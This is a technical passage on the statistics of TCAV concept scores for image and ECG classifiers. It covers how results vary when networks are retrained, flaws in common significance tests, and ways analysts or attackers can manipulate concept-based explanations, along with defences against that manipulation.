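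| Mean squared error for μ = 0.1σ | 100 examples | 400 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Sign count, one CAV | 0.159 | 0.023 |
| Sign count, five batches | 0.151 | 0.065 |

Splitting reduces the error slightly with 100 examples but nearly triples it with 400. For a neutral concept, where 0.5 is the sensible answer, splitting always helps.

The conflict exists only if the total number of negatives is fixed, which it rarely is with random photographs. An analyst can draw 300 new ones for each of 50 runs. The average then becomes steadier without moving closer to 0.5, because no run has fewer negatives. The total matters when negatives are scarce, as with skin images that an expert has labelled as lacking a feature. One difference-of-means CAV with a smooth score makes better use of those images. Both teams would use all the data at once for steering a model or removing a shortcut, which require a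 single vector.

Neither approach removes the uncertainty that comes from a small concept set. If every run reuses the same 50 striped pictures, the spread between runs understates how much another analyst's result could differ. Also drawing a random subset of the concept pictures in each run would give a more realistic spread, although it wouldn't capture the variation from using pictures from a different source.

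### Five networks for one heart condition

Retraining is a harsher test, but fewer researchers apply it because it takes much more computation than drawing new negatives. *Can We Trust Concept-Based ECG Explanations?* (Jennah, Indjaren and colleagues, 2026) applied it to a network that detects atrial fibrillation, a common disorder in which the heart beats irregularly. The data were 84 electrocardiograms, each about a day long, cut into ten-second windows. The original network reached an AUC of 0.976 on patients who were not in its training data.

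The researchers took three concepts from the dataset's annotations: irregular heartbeat timing, abnormal (ectopic) beats, and the time between the window and a change of rhythm. They tested each concept at an early, a middle and a final layer. For every combination, they trained 200 CAVs with logistic regression, drawing up to 300 windows with the concept and 300 without it each time, and compared the scores with those of CAVs trained on random labels.

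All three concepts are related to atrial fibrillation, so a CAV could learn to detect the disorder instead of the concept. The researchers therefore rebuilt the CAVs from windows without atrial fibrillation. Six of the nine results kept their direction and significance. At the final layer, irregular timing changed from a negative to a positive association, and abnormal beats became significant. At the middle layer, distance to a rhythm change lost its significance.

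They then trained four more copies of the network, changing only the initial weights and the order of the training data, and repeated the controlled analysis on each. The table shows how many of the five networks had a significant positive or negative association.

| Concept | Layer | Positive | Negative | Not significant | Published verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular timing | Early | 5 | 0 | 0 | Replicates |
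| Irregular timing | Middle | 2 | 2 | 1 | Reversal |
| Irregular timing | Final | 3 | 0 | 2 | Inconclusive |
| Abnormal beats | Early | 5 | 0 | 0 | Replicates |
| Abnormal beats | Middle | 3 | 2 | 0 | Reversal |
| Abnormal beats | Final | 4 | 0 | 1 | Inconclusive |
| Distance to rhythm change | Early | 2 | 3 | 0 | Reversal |
| Distance to rhythm change | Middle | 0 | 4 | 1 | Replicates |
| Distance to rhythm change | Final | 2 | 2 | 1 | Reversal |

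Jennah and colleagues count three replications, two inconclusive results and four reversals. Under their rule, a result replicates only if it is significant in the same direction in the original network and all four copies. Distance to a rhythm change at the middle layer doesn't qualify, because it was significant in the four copies but not in the original network. Applying the rule strictly gives two replications, three inconclusive results and four reversals.

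The rule also makes reversals easier to find than replications, since one significant disagreement with the original network is enough. All four reversals would remain if the rule required two disagreements, and two would remain if it required three. Still, the results are more consistent than chance. If each direction were random, all five networks would agree one time in 16, or in an average of about half a combination out of nine. They agreed in three of the nine, counting the nonsignificant result.

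Results from the original network alone did not indicate that any combinations would reverse. The four that later did were all significant in that network, and all kept their direction when the researchers removed the windows with atrial fibrillation. Each network's 200 CAVs differed only in the windows used, so they could not measure the effect of retraining.

This case study used one architecture, one collection of recordings and five training runs, and Jennah and colleagues don't offer it as an estimate of how common reversals are. Their table for the five networks lists directions and significance but not scores. With 200 CAVs on each side of the comparison, even a small difference from the baseline can be significant, so some reversals could be changes from slightly above the baseline to slightly below it. Jennah and colleagues list two earlier studies that applied TCAV to heart and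 brain recordings, but neither compared several trained networks.

### Different networks or faulty vectors

A reversal may reflect a real difference between networks, because a TCAV score describes one trained network, and two networks with the same accuracy can rely on different features. Such a difference is plausible for distance to a rhythm change. A ten-second window may contain little trace of a change that happens minutes later, so training may not push the network's response in either direction. Any small response would then be due to chance in the training run, and its sign would differ between networks. Using more negatives would only measure each network's response more precisely.

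Irregular timing is harder to explain this way. It is a defining feature of atrial fibrillation, so it would be odd for an accurate network to become less confident of the diagnosis as the timing becomes more irregular. But the controlled CAVs come from windows without the disorder, where the irregularity has other causes. An accurate network has to distinguish these windows from atrial fibrillation, so a vector for this kind of irregularity might correctly point away from the diagnosis.

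But the original network's score for irregular timing was positive at the early layer, negative at the middle layer and positive at the final layer. By the chain rule, the vectors at these layers must represent different changes. Whatever causes them to differ between layers could also cause them to differ between networks.

The classifier is a likely cause of the reversals. Jennah and colleagues used logistic regression, which gives a filter CAV, whose sensitivity can change sign when an activation is merely rescaled. Retraining can easily alter the scales, so some reversals might disappear if the researchers recomputed the scores with differences of means and without scaling the vectors to length one.

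Changing the input would separate the two explanations more directly. A researcher could shift the heartbeats in a normal recording to make the timing irregular and feed the result to all five networks. If the output for atrial fibrillation rose in all five while their TCAV scores differed in direction, the problem would be in the vectors. If the output rose in some and fell in others, the networks themselves would differ, and each network's score might be correct.

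How much retraining matters also depends on the claim. A hospital that uses one network needs to know how that network behaves, and a different result from a retrained copy doesn't refute the score. A researcher who claims that networks trained on these recordings treat abnormal beats as a sign of atrial fibrillation is making a claim about the training procedure, and needs several training runs to support it. The sample size is then the number of networks, however many CAVs the researcher computes for each.

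## Testing whether a score is significant

Even random pictures produce a CAV, so analysts need a way to distinguish a score for "striped" from a score for a CAV trained on random pictures. They usually train many CAVs and run a t-test on their scores. DFKI, a German research centre for AI, describes significance tests against random baselines as a common way to check explanations.

For one concept, one class and one layer, the test has five steps.

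1. Draw a random negative set, train a CAV that separates the concept set from it, and compute the TCAV score.
2. Repeat with new negative sets but the same concept set until there are n scores, with average m and standard deviation s.
3. Choose a null hypothesis, the assumption that the test tries to reject. Either the true average score is 0.5, or it equals the average score of random CAVs.
4. Divide the observed gap by its standard error, the typical size of a gap that chance alone would produce. The result is t.
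5. Convert t into a p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if the null hypothesis is true. If it is below a threshold, often 0.05, the concept counts as significant.

For a null of 0.5, and for n random CAVs with average m_r and standard deviation s_r, the formulas are

t = (m − 0.5) / (s / √n)

t = (m − m_r) / √(s²/n + s_r²/n)

### One test in four versions

The details differ even between the original paper and the software that accompanies it, whose zebra example Li describes in a textbook chapter.

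| Version | Null | Runs | Threshold for p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original paper | 0.5 | Typically 500 | α/2, where α is the usual threshold |
| Official software, zebra example | Scores of random CAVs | 10 | 0.05, uncorrected |
| Captum's text tutorial | "Neutral" scores from the same CAVs | 5 | 0.05, uncorrected |
| Nicolson and colleagues | Scores of random CAVs | 30 | 0.01, uncorrected |

The two main nulls usually agree because random CAVs score close to 0.5 on average. They differ if some inputs have zero gradients. For example, if 30% of the zebra pictures do, random CAVs average about 0.35, and a test against 0.5 would make a neutral concept look like a significant negative influence. Comparing the concept's score with those of random CAVs avoids this error.

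The number of runs varies even more than the table shows. An example in the guide to Kim and colleagues' software sets the number of random experiments to 2. With two scores in each group, t has to exceed 4.3 to be significant at 5%, so the test would detect only very consistent effects.

The Captum library returns scores without p-values and leaves the test to the user. Captum's *TCAV NLP*, a tutorial, demonstrates one on a small classifier that rates film reviews. It trains five CAVs, each of which separates the same positive adjectives from a different sample of "neutral" text, and scores them on three positive sentences. For each CAV, Captum returns one score for the adjectives and one for the neutral text. As with any two concepts contrasted with each other, these add up to 1 unless a sensitivity is exactly zero. The tutorial then compares the five adjective scores with the five neutral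 scores as if all ten were independent:

t = (m − (1 − m)) / √(2s²/n) = √2 × (m − 0.5) / (s / √n)

This t is 1.41 times as large as the one from a test against 0.5, although the neutral scores contain no new information. The software also calculates the p-value as if there were ten independent scores instead of five. If the scores are normally distributed, a concept with no effect passes the 5% threshold about 18% of the time. With three sentences, a score can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. If all five adjective scores are 1, s is zero, t is infinite and the p-value is 0. The tutorial is a demonstration, but analysts who reuse its code will make the same error.

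### More runs, smaller p-values

An analyst can add as many runs as they like, and t grows with the square root of the number of runs. Suppose a concept's average score is 0.02 above that of random CAVs, and the scores in both groups have a standard deviation of 0.1. With 20 runs per group, t is about 0.6 and the p-value is about 0.5. With 500 runs per group, t is about 3.2 and the p-value is below 0.002. The network and the gap are the same in both cases, and the gap is too small to matter for most purposes.

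At the original paper's usual setting of 500 runs, an average TCAV score can pass the test by differing only slightly from 0.5. A TCAV score lies between 0 and 1, so its standard deviation is at most about 0.5, and the standard error over 500 runs is at most about 0.022. Any average more than about 0.05 away from 0.5 therefore passes.

Kim and colleagues report that the test filtered out CAVs for "dotted" that had high scores for zebras at one layer of GoogleNet. This is puzzling because an average well above 0.5 could not have failed the test with 500 runs. Either the high scores came from a few individual CAVs, or the researchers used far fewer runs in this case. They also call the result spurious because dots should not matter for zebras, but this is a common-sense judgment that the test cannot make.

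Reporting the gap with an interval solves this problem. In the example with 500 runs, the gap is 0.02 with a 95% interval from 0.008 to 0.032, so a reader can see that the effect is statistically significant but tiny.

### One concept set, 500 times

That interval is still too narrow for most claims. A t-test assumes independent observations from the population the claim is about. A claim that the network's zebra output depends on stripes covers other striped pictures and other zebras, but all 500 scores use the same concept set and the same collection of zebras, and only the negative set changes. Treating them as 500 independent observations is called pseudo-replication, and it is like taking one patient's blood pressure 500 times and reporting a sample of 500.

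An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose the average score varies between sets of 50 concept pictures with a standard deviation of 0.08, and the score for any one set varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.1. Suppose also that the concept has no consistent effect, so its average score over all possible concept sets is exactly 0.5. An analyst who tests one concept set against 0.5 gets the following results.

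| Runs | Standard error in the t-test | Actual standard error | Chance of a significant result at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.022 | 0.083 | 58% |
| 500 | 0.0045 | 0.080 | 91% |

More runs make the test worse because they shrink the standard error in the formula but hardly change the actual error, nearly all of which comes from the choice of concept pictures.

The choice of class examples also adds sampling error. With 100 zebra pictures, a score near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.05. With the three sentences in Captum's tutorial, the standard error is about 0.29. The t-test doesn't account for this error, because every run uses the same inputs.

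Even the negative sets may not be independent. In their image experiments, Wenkmann and Garreau drew negatives with replacement from a pool of 1,000 pictures. Two sets of 300 drawn this way share about 67 distinct pictures. With more runs, the average score approaches the value for that pool, which may differ from the value for photographs in general. Random CAVs have a similar problem when analysts make them from pairs of random sets, as Nicolson and colleagues did. Thirty sets form 435 pairs, but each set appears in 29 of them, so the pairs provide much less evidence than 435 independent draws would.

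*Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* (Rahman, Islam and colleagues, 2026) measured the error caused by choosing the wrong sample unit in a different test, which counted generated image sequences instead of classifiers. For classifiers trained on shuffled labels, that test gave significant positive effects in 13% of cases.

### What it takes to beat a random CAV

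If "striped" still scored higher than random CAVs after an analyst corrected all of this, the result would show that the striped pictures give a more consistent direction than chance does, but not that stripes are the reason.

The two image sets used to train a random CAV differ only by chance, so its direction changes with every draw. Images that have anything in common, such as pictures of boats, sepia prints or photographs from one website, give a direction that stays roughly the same across runs. The true average score for that direction will rarely be exactly 0.5, so with enough runs nearly every such collection passes the test.

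The last layer of a ResNet gives the clearest example, because the gradient there is the same for every input. Suppose the CAVs for "boat" always have a tiny positive dot product with the zebra gradient. All 20 boat CAVs then score 1. Of 20 random CAVs, about ten score 1 and the rest score 0. The test gives a t of about 4.4 and a p-value of about 0.0001, although a step towards "boat" barely changes the zebra logit. A "red" CAV that contains a trace of "triangle" passes the test in the same way.

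Captum's tutorial shows how easily the concept examples and neutral examples can differ in something irrelevant to the concept. Most of its concept examples are one or two positive words surrounded by full stops, while its neutral examples are snippets of poetry up to seven words long. A CAV could separate the two sets by the full stops alone, so a significant score wouldn't show whether the classifier responds to the positive words or to the punctuation.

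Other nulls are harder to beat.

| Null | Explanation that a significant result makes unlikely | Explanation that remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Random CAVs | The direction is sampling noise | Any consistent difference between the two sets |
| Shuffled concept labels | The direction is noise in these particular pictures | Any consistent difference between the two sets |
| Coherent but irrelevant concepts | Any organised set of pictures would score this high | A second concept in the concept set |
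| Matched alternative | The score comes from something both sets share | Some other difference between the matched sets |

**Shuffled labels.** The analyst mixes the concept pictures with the negatives, deals them at random into two new sets and retrains the CAV. Doing this many times gives a permutation test. If k of R shuffled versions score at least as far from 0.5 as the real one, the p-value is

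p = (k + 1) / (R + 1)

This test treats the pictures, not the runs, as the sample. If the real score is an average over many negative sets, the analyst has to average each shuffled score in the same way, and adding runs alone then cannot make a trivial gap significant. The test takes little compute if the CAV is a difference of means, because each shuffle only requires new averages of the same dot products between gradients and activations. However, the pictures in a shuffled set have no more in common than those in a random set, so a set of boat pictures can score as significant against this null just as easily as against one built from random sets.

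**Irrelevant concepts.** The score for "striped" can also be compared with the scores of concepts that should not matter to the zebra class, which might be boats, lamps and brickwork. Each concept needs as many pictures as the striped set, from the same source and with the same negatives. The formula for the p-value stays the same, with irrelevant concepts in place of shuffles. With 19 of them, the smallest possible p-value is 0.05. It is hard to know which concepts are irrelevant. If the network responds to brickwork because it looks striped, the test for "striped" is too strict. Even then, the result supports a useful statement, such as "stripes score higher than 18 of 19 other concepts".

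**Matched alternatives.** In the tutorial, the analyst could replace the positive adjectives with neutral ones and keep the full stops. If a neutral adjective like "wooden" scored about the same as "wonderful", punctuation would be the likely cause. This null is the most informative of the four for a named concept, but the analyst has to think of the right alternative and match it closely.

### Testing 384 combinations

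Most studies test more than one concept. Nicolson and colleagues used 16 concepts and 6 classes for their ImageNet network. Testing every combination at four layers would take 16 × 6 × 4 = 384 tests. If no concept had any effect and every p-value were correct, about 19 tests would still pass at the 5% threshold, and about four at the 1% threshold that Nicolson and colleagues used. An analyst who reported only the tests that passed would be reporting only false positives.

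The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. Here the threshold becomes 0.05 / 384, or about 0.00013, which keeps the chance of any false positive among the 384 tests at or below 5%. However, many real but moderate effects fail to meet this stricter threshold.

The Benjamini-Hochberg correction is more lenient. It limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the results that pass. The analyst sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the k-th one with

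0.05 × k / 384

The largest p-value below its own limit sets the cutoff, and all results with p-values up to that cutoff count as significant. For example, the limit for the 100th smallest p-value is 0.013. If that p-value is 0.012, at least 100 results are significant. On average, no more than about 5% of the results that pass this test are false positives. The Bonferroni correction would keep only results with p-values below 0.00013.

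Kim and colleagues used a Bonferroni correction for two tests, which they say controls the false discovery rate "further". But one of their charts for GoogleNet shows three textures at ten layers for the class "golf ball", which makes 30 tests for a single class. Li recommends dividing the significance threshold by the number of concepts, which is closer to what the correction requires but still leaves out classes and layers. Li's own example omits the correction, citing the small number of random sets, but that number doesn't affect how many hypotheses the analyst tests.

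The tests also depend on one another, because each concept set is used for all 6 classes and 4 layers. A misleading background in one set can therefore produce up to 24 false positives. Bonferroni is valid under any dependence, while Benjamini-Hochberg is guaranteed to be valid only for independent tests and some forms of positive dependence. Benjamini-Yekutieli, a version of Benjamini-Hochberg that is valid under any dependence, is about 6.5 times stricter than the original with 384 tests.

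Neither correction helps if the uncorrected p-values are wrong. The earlier gap of 0.02 would pass even the Bonferroni threshold with about 730 runs per group, which a modern computer can easily handle.

### Concepts that fail the test

Kim and colleagues show only the results that passed the significance test and put asterisks in place of the others. Their software draws a bar of height 0.01 for each concept that failed. A reader who overlooks the marking could mistake a missing result for a strong negative influence.

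Leaving out the failures also exaggerates the effects that remain. Suppose a concept's true average score is 0.52 and its scores have a standard deviation of 0.1. Only averages above about 0.547 or below about 0.453 pass a test against 0.5 with 20 runs. If this concept appears among the published results, its effect will look more than twice as large as it is. Readers also can't apply their own correction for multiple tests if the analyst doesn't say how many concepts failed.

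A concept can fail the test and still have an effect. The score may be too noisy, or there may be too few runs. The concept also fails if a step along the CAV strongly raises the logit for half of the class and strongly lowers it for the other half, because every run then gives a score of 0.5. A histogram of the sensitivities would show two separate groups in this case, but a single group around zero if the concept had little effect.

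A passing score for stripes and a failing score for dots do not show that stripes matter more. Suppose the average scores are 0.56 for stripes and 0.54 for dots, each with a standard error of 0.025. Tested against 0.5, stripes have a t of 2.4 and pass, while dots have a t of 1.6 and fail. But the difference between the averages is 0.02, with a standard error of 0.035 if they are independent, which gives a t of only 0.6. It is better to train both CAVs against the same negative sets and test the difference in scores run by run.

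### Resampling the concept set

To get an interval that reflects the limited number of concept pictures, the analyst can resample them along with the negatives. One simple method is the bootstrap:

1. Draw 50 pictures from the 50 in the concept set, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all. Do the same with the class pictures.
2. Train CAVs with, say, 20 new negative sets and average their scores.
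3. Repeat both steps 200 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages.

The spread of these averages is itself the estimate of uncertainty. Dividing it by √200 would be a mistake, because resampling creates no new striped pictures. In the invented case with two sources of variation, the interval would extend roughly 0.16 on either side of the average, whereas the t-test with 500 runs implies 0.009.

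The method needs 4,000 CAVs, which is practical if they are computed as differences of means. Its intervals are approximate, especially when many sensitivities are close to zero. Rahman and colleagues used a simpler method in their melanoma audit, drawing a new concept set and a new random set for each of 20 runs. If the pool of concept pictures is small, the concept sets overlap, and a t-test on the 20 scores still understates the uncertainty.

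Resampling can't reveal a flaw that all 50 pictures share, such as grass in every background. Finding such a flaw requires a second concept set from another source.

### Tests that allow the analyst to stop at any time

An ordinary t-test also assumes that the analyst fixed the number of runs in advance. Someone who checks the p-value after every run and stops once it falls below 0.05 has many chances to get a false positive. Testing by betting remains valid when the analyst checks and stops this way.

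The analyst starts with an imaginary wealth of 1 and bets part of it on each new observation, at odds that would be fair if the null hypothesis were true. Under the null, no betting strategy makes a profit on average, and the probability that the wealth ever reaches 1/α is at most α. With α = 0.05, the analyst can reject the null as soon as the wealth reaches 20, however many observations that takes.

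Suppose each observation is the score from a freshly collected concept set, and that under the null hypothesis scores above and below 0.5 are equally likely. The analyst bets half of the current wealth on "above" each time, which multiplies the wealth by 1.5 after a win and by 0.5 after a loss. Starting from a wealth of 1, eight wins in a row bring it to 25.6, enough to reject the null. The guarantee depends on fresh observations because scores from a reused concept set tend to fall on the same side of 0.5, so the wealth can grow quickly even for a concept with no consistent effect.

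Teneggi and Sulam (2024), in *Testing Semantic Importance via Betting*, use this principle to test concepts without a TCAV score. They define importance as statistical dependence between a concept and the network's output, and rank concepts by how quickly the tests reject independence. The sample consists of inputs, so retraining a vector can't inflate the sample size.

A network's output can depend statistically on a concept that the network doesn't use. In the version of Elements where only triangles can be red, the output for "striped triangles" depends on red even if the network ignores colour. Teneggi and Sulam therefore also test conditional independence, in this case whether red still provides information about the output once the other concepts are known. The test needs a good model of how the concepts vary together, and those concepts must include "triangle". If red and triangle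 always occur together, neither adds information once the other is known, so a correct test would have no power to find either important, even in a network that relies on colour alone.

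## Deliberate manipulation of concept scores

People can deliberately change a concept score through the same factors that change it by accident. A company might want to show that its skin cancer network ignores rulers, while a competitor might want to show the opposite. Either could alter the concept set, the negative set or the model. The model doesn't use the two sets to make predictions, so altering them leaves its predictions unchanged, and testing its accuracy can't reveal the manipulation.

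Published attacks require different kinds of access. In the 2023 workshop paper *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification*, Brown and Kvinge assume that the attacker can alter the concept pictures and has a copy of the model or a similar one. The attack by Schnoor and colleagues works on the representation inside the network. Other researchers alter the model itself, though they have tested this on explanations other than concept activation vectors.

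Someone could also alter the inputs under study. Kim and colleagues made a network misclassify other pictures as zebras and found that the TCAV scores for these pictures were distributed differently from those for real zebras, which could help detect such attacks. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (Sinha and Zhang, 2025) describes attacks on concept bottleneck models, which predict from a list of concept scores. These attacks remove a concept from the explanation or add one without changing the prediction. *When Interpretability Becomes a Liability* (Sridhar, 2026) studies attacks on the concept scores that change the prediction. All of these attacks alter the inputs, whereas an altered concept set affects every score computed from it.

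### Corgis and honeycombs

Brown and Kvinge tried to hide concepts that matter to a class, and to promote concepts that don't, by subtly changing the concept pictures. To hide a concept, they moved the network's activations for its pictures towards the average for unrelated random photographs. To promote one, they moved the activations towards the average for a concept that does matter to the class. Their main network was InceptionV1 (also known as GoogLeNet), trained on ImageNet. For each concept, they used 40 pictures and 70 negative sets of 50 random pictures.

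The table shows the scores of "striped" for the class "zebra" at four layers, from earlier to later.

| Striped pictures | Layer 3a | Layer 3b | Layer 4a | Layer 4b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| With random noise | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Altered to affect the layer tested | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.42 |
| Altered to affect a later layer, 4d | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.18 |

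The last row shows that the attacker doesn't need to know which layer the analyst will test. The table's values are magnitude scores, not sign counts. The paper defines the magnitude score as the average sensitivity, but the researchers used Captum, whose version is neutral at 0.5. If the values are on that scale, the altered pictures made stripes count against zebra rather than just hiding them.

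Brown and Kvinge also conclude that concept-based methods are brittle even without an attacker, based on the effect of random noise. In this table, however, noise had a large effect at only one layer and never moved a score below 0.5.

The attack also worked on other concepts, though its effect varied. Altered pictures of scaly textures greatly lowered the scores for several snake classes, but the score for "green snake" at layer 3b hardly fell. In a ResNet-18 trained on bird species, the attack changed the scores of bird attributes for Brewer's blackbird. Altering pictures of corgis, dumbbells and bubbly textures raised their scores for the class "honeycomb" at all six layers tested.

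The researchers then used striped pictures altered for InceptionV1 to analyse two other networks. The score for zebra fell significantly at all three layers tested in MobileNetV2 and in four of the five blocks tested in a vision transformer. An attacker may therefore not need access to the model under study, although this test covered only one concept and one class.

He and colleagues repeated the attack with sign counts. They altered dotted pictures to resemble striped ones at one layer of GoogLeNet. At that layer, the "dotted" score for zebra rose from 0.52 to 0.96, and the average over all layers rose from 0.46 to 0.75.

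### Why forty pictures are enough

A deliberate change to an image can alter an activation far more than random noise of the same size. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels consists of about 150,000 numbers. Suppose an activation is roughly a weighted sum of them, with weights of similar size. If someone changes every number by the same small amount, always in the direction that raises the activation, the effects add up. If the directions are random, most of the effects cancel, and the total is typically smaller by a factor of √150,000, or nearly 400. Real networks aren't linear, so this estimate is only a rough guide.

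The CAV then turns with the pictures. Suppose it is a difference of means, and someone moves the activations of all the corgi pictures a fraction t of the way towards the average honeycombed picture. Before scaling to length one, the new CAV is a mixture of the two original ones, and so is its sensitivity:

S_new = (1 − t) S_corgi + t S_honeycombed

If S_corgi is −0.5 and S_honeycombed is 5 for every picture in the class, the combined sensitivity becomes positive once t exceeds 1/11. At t = 0.1, the CAV turns by only about 6 degrees if the two original CAVs are equally long and at right angles, but the TCAV score and Captum's magnitude score both jump from 0 to 1. Of the three measures, only the average sensitivity reflects how small the change is, moving from −0.5 to 0.05.

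This doesn't explain how the attack hid the stripes. The unrelated pictures and the negatives were both random photographs, so moving the striped pictures towards the average of the unrelated ones would shorten a difference of means without changing its direction. The fall below 0.5 suggests that the altered pictures gained a new shared feature, perhaps a trace of the alteration, which the classifier used to tell them from the negatives.

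### Choosing the vector or the negatives

In *Concept Activation Vectors*, Schnoor and colleagues study a worst case. They choose a positive or negative sign for the sensitivities of each of three classes, then optimise the vector so that the sensitivities have the chosen sign for as many inputs as possible. They demonstrate this at one layer of a ResNet-18 with CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes. Histograms for two choices of signs show the sensitivities moving as intended, which pushes the TCAV scores towards 0 or 1, though the paper doesn't list the scores.

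Simple algebra shows why this can work. Let g₁, …, g_n be the gradients for n class pictures, and let s₁, …, s_n be the signs that the attacker wants. The equations

g_i · v = s_i for every i

always have a solution v if the gradients are linearly independent, which is possible whenever n is no larger than the number of entries in an activation. Many layers have thousands of entries. Anyone who can choose v freely can then produce any TCAV score, whatever the network has learned.

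An outsider has much less freedom. To get a chosen v from a difference of means, the negatives' mean activation would have to equal the concept set's mean minus some multiple of v, and there may be no pictures that produce such a mean. For instance, activations directly after a ReLU cannot be negative, so their mean cannot be either. Someone with enough access to set the vector directly could also change the reported score. Schnoor and colleagues leave a general study of robustness to future work.

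A more realistic attacker would select negatives from real photographs, since the negatives help set the CAV's direction. Suppose the positions of 1,000 photographs along the zebra gradient follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The average of 50 random photographs typically lies about 0.14 from the overall average. The average of the 50 highest lies about 2.06 above it, which lowers the concept sensitivity by the same amount. The 1/N law that Wenkmann and Garreau found does not limit this shift, because it holds only for random draws.

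In *Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling*, Laberge, Aïvodji and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this kind of selection on SHAP, a method that explains predictions by comparison with a background sample. They chose the sample to make a sensitive feature look less important without changing the model, and their simulated audit did not detect the manipulation. They did not test TCAV.

### Altering the model

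Altering the model is harder, because its predictions have to stay the same. It is possible because ordinary inputs determine a network's output only in the directions in which those inputs vary. Suppose n · a = c for the activation a of every zebra picture, where n is some fixed direction. Someone could then add k(n · a − c) to the zebra logit. The extra term is zero for all zebra pictures, but it changes the concept sensitivity to

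S_new = ∇h · v + k(n · v)

If the original sensitivity is 2, n · v is 0.1 and k is −50, the new sensitivity is −3.

*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) reports experiments based on this idea, in which researchers chose the gradient-based explanations they wanted and retrained networks to produce them while keeping the outputs nearly the same. Similarly, *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots* (2024) describes a ResNet-50 altered so that a visualisation of its "wolf spider" output looked more like a Dalmatian.

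Neither experiment involved CAVs, and the formula suggests that the alteration wouldn't always work. If the concept pictures and the negatives also satisfy n · a = c, a difference of means gives n · v = 0, and the score doesn't change. The alteration therefore works only if the concept pictures differ from ordinary inputs, as close-ups of textures differ from photographs of animals. An auditor with a copy of the original network could also detect it by comparing logits. In the example, with v an unscaled difference of means, the average zebra logit of the striped pictures would fall by 5 relative to that of the negatives.

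### Defences and their limits

A fixed public probe dataset with file fingerprints (short codes that change if a file changes) lets anyone check that the pictures match the published ones, but it doesn't help if someone altered the pictures before publication. Brown and Kvinge call the small concept set a "single point of failure" because many analyses may reuse the same few pictures. A developer who knows the test pictures in advance could also tune the model to get the desired scores on them.

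Having someone else choose the concept sets after the model is final prevents such tuning. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) give a general reason not to leave the choice to the developer in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*. A bank that refuses a loan has an interest in giving an explanation the applicant can't contest, and explanation methods leave it many options. Their argument concerns explanations of single decisions, but TCAV offers at least as many choices. They also argue that examiners would often do better to test the decisions directly. For the skin cancer network, this could mean adding rulers to pictures and comparing the outputs.

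Comparing a concept set with independent ones could reveal that it was altered, but unaltered sets can also produce different CAVs, as ADE20k and Pascal did. Comparing the suspect pictures with their clean originals is a much better test, if those originals are available. Repeating the analysis on a second network is less useful because alterations that affect one network can also affect another.

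Inspecting the pictures may not reveal the manipulation either, because the altered pictures still show stripes. Their labels are therefore correct, which limits how much better labelling can help. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) deliberately contaminated 20% of the reference examples given to a labelling model, which also had a text description of each concept. The model's false positive rate was 23.2% for negatives related to the contamination and 19.8% for the others. This result is encouraging for mislabelled examples, but it does not apply to correctly labelled pictures with altered pixels.

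Visualising the CAV with DeepDream failed to reveal the manipulation in a small test. Images generated from the altered CAVs still resembled stripes, scales or honeycomb, apart from odd colours. For stripes, this held even at layers where the zebra score had fallen to 0.30 and 0.18.

Robust estimation helps when only a few pictures are bad. *ConEx* (2026) uses a difference of means because earlier work found it more robust to perturbations than classifiers such as support vector machines. The example with five zebras fits this: replacing one random picture turned the support vector machine's CAV by 16 degrees, but would turn a difference of means by only about 4. Yet the TCAV score would still fall from 0.8 to 0.4, because two sensitivities become exactly zero. A median would limit the influence of a minority of altered pictures even more. Neither can help if someone has altered all 40. (Despite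 its name, the adversarial TCAV of Soni and colleagues is a way to compute steadier CAVs, not an attack.)

He and colleagues tested their global CAV, which merges the vectors from many layers. Under the attack on "dotted", its score at the targeted layer rose from 0.38 to 0.49, a much smaller rise than the ordinary CAV's. Its average score over layers still rose from 0.37 to 0.53, crossing the neutral point. This was a single case study, and the attack targeted one layer without accounting for the merging, so an attacker who knew about the defence might do better.

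### Selective reporting needs no attack

An analyst can often get a particular score by choosing among legitimate settings. In GoogLeNet, He and colleagues found that all the concepts they tested for zebra had high scores at layer 4e, even without an attack. An analyst could report only that layer and claim that dots matter for zebras. Their figures imply that the scores for "dotted" differ by about 0.73 between the lowest-scoring and highest-scoring layers, if the published range ratio of 1.576 is relative to the mean. (Their formula divides by the maximum, which couldn't give that value.) By comparison, the deliberate attack raised the score by 0.44 at its target layer.

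An analyst can also manipulate the score by choosing which concept pictures to use. Suppose a concept has no effect, and its average score varies between concept sets with a standard deviation of 0.08, as in the earlier example. An analyst who tries ten sets and reports the highest score will get about 0.62 on average. With 500 runs on that set, the result will look highly significant.

Sharma, Mukherjee and colleagues (2024), in *X-Hacking*, call the deliberate version of this "lying through omission". They searched automatically for models that were more accurate than a baseline but gave a different explanation. In about a third of their 23 datasets, they found no model that beat the baseline and also moved its most important feature out of the top three. In about another third, nearly every more accurate model moved it out. An analyst using TCAV can get a different explanation without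 changing the model.

An analyst can also bias the scores without being dishonest. Someone who expects a model to rely on stripes but not dots may accept a high score for stripes at once, but suspect a bad layer and try another after seeing a high score for dots. Each decision is reasonable, but the published scores will tend to confirm what the analyst expected.

Selective reporting is also harder to detect than altered pictures, because the pictures, model and code are all genuine and the published score is reproducible. Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*. Counterfactual explanations state what would have to change for a different decision. In one example, they selected explanations that avoided sensitive features such as sex. An auditor with the full stated procedure would have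 found no discrepancies in the first ten cases and eight in the first 100. Even a complete check can't reveal alternatives that someone tried but didn't report.

They therefore recommend standard, reproducible procedures rather than trying to detect cherry-picking afterwards. For TCAV, this would mean registering the concept sets, the source of the negative examples, the classifier, the layers and the statistical test before computing any scores, and then publishing every result.

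## Checks against known answers

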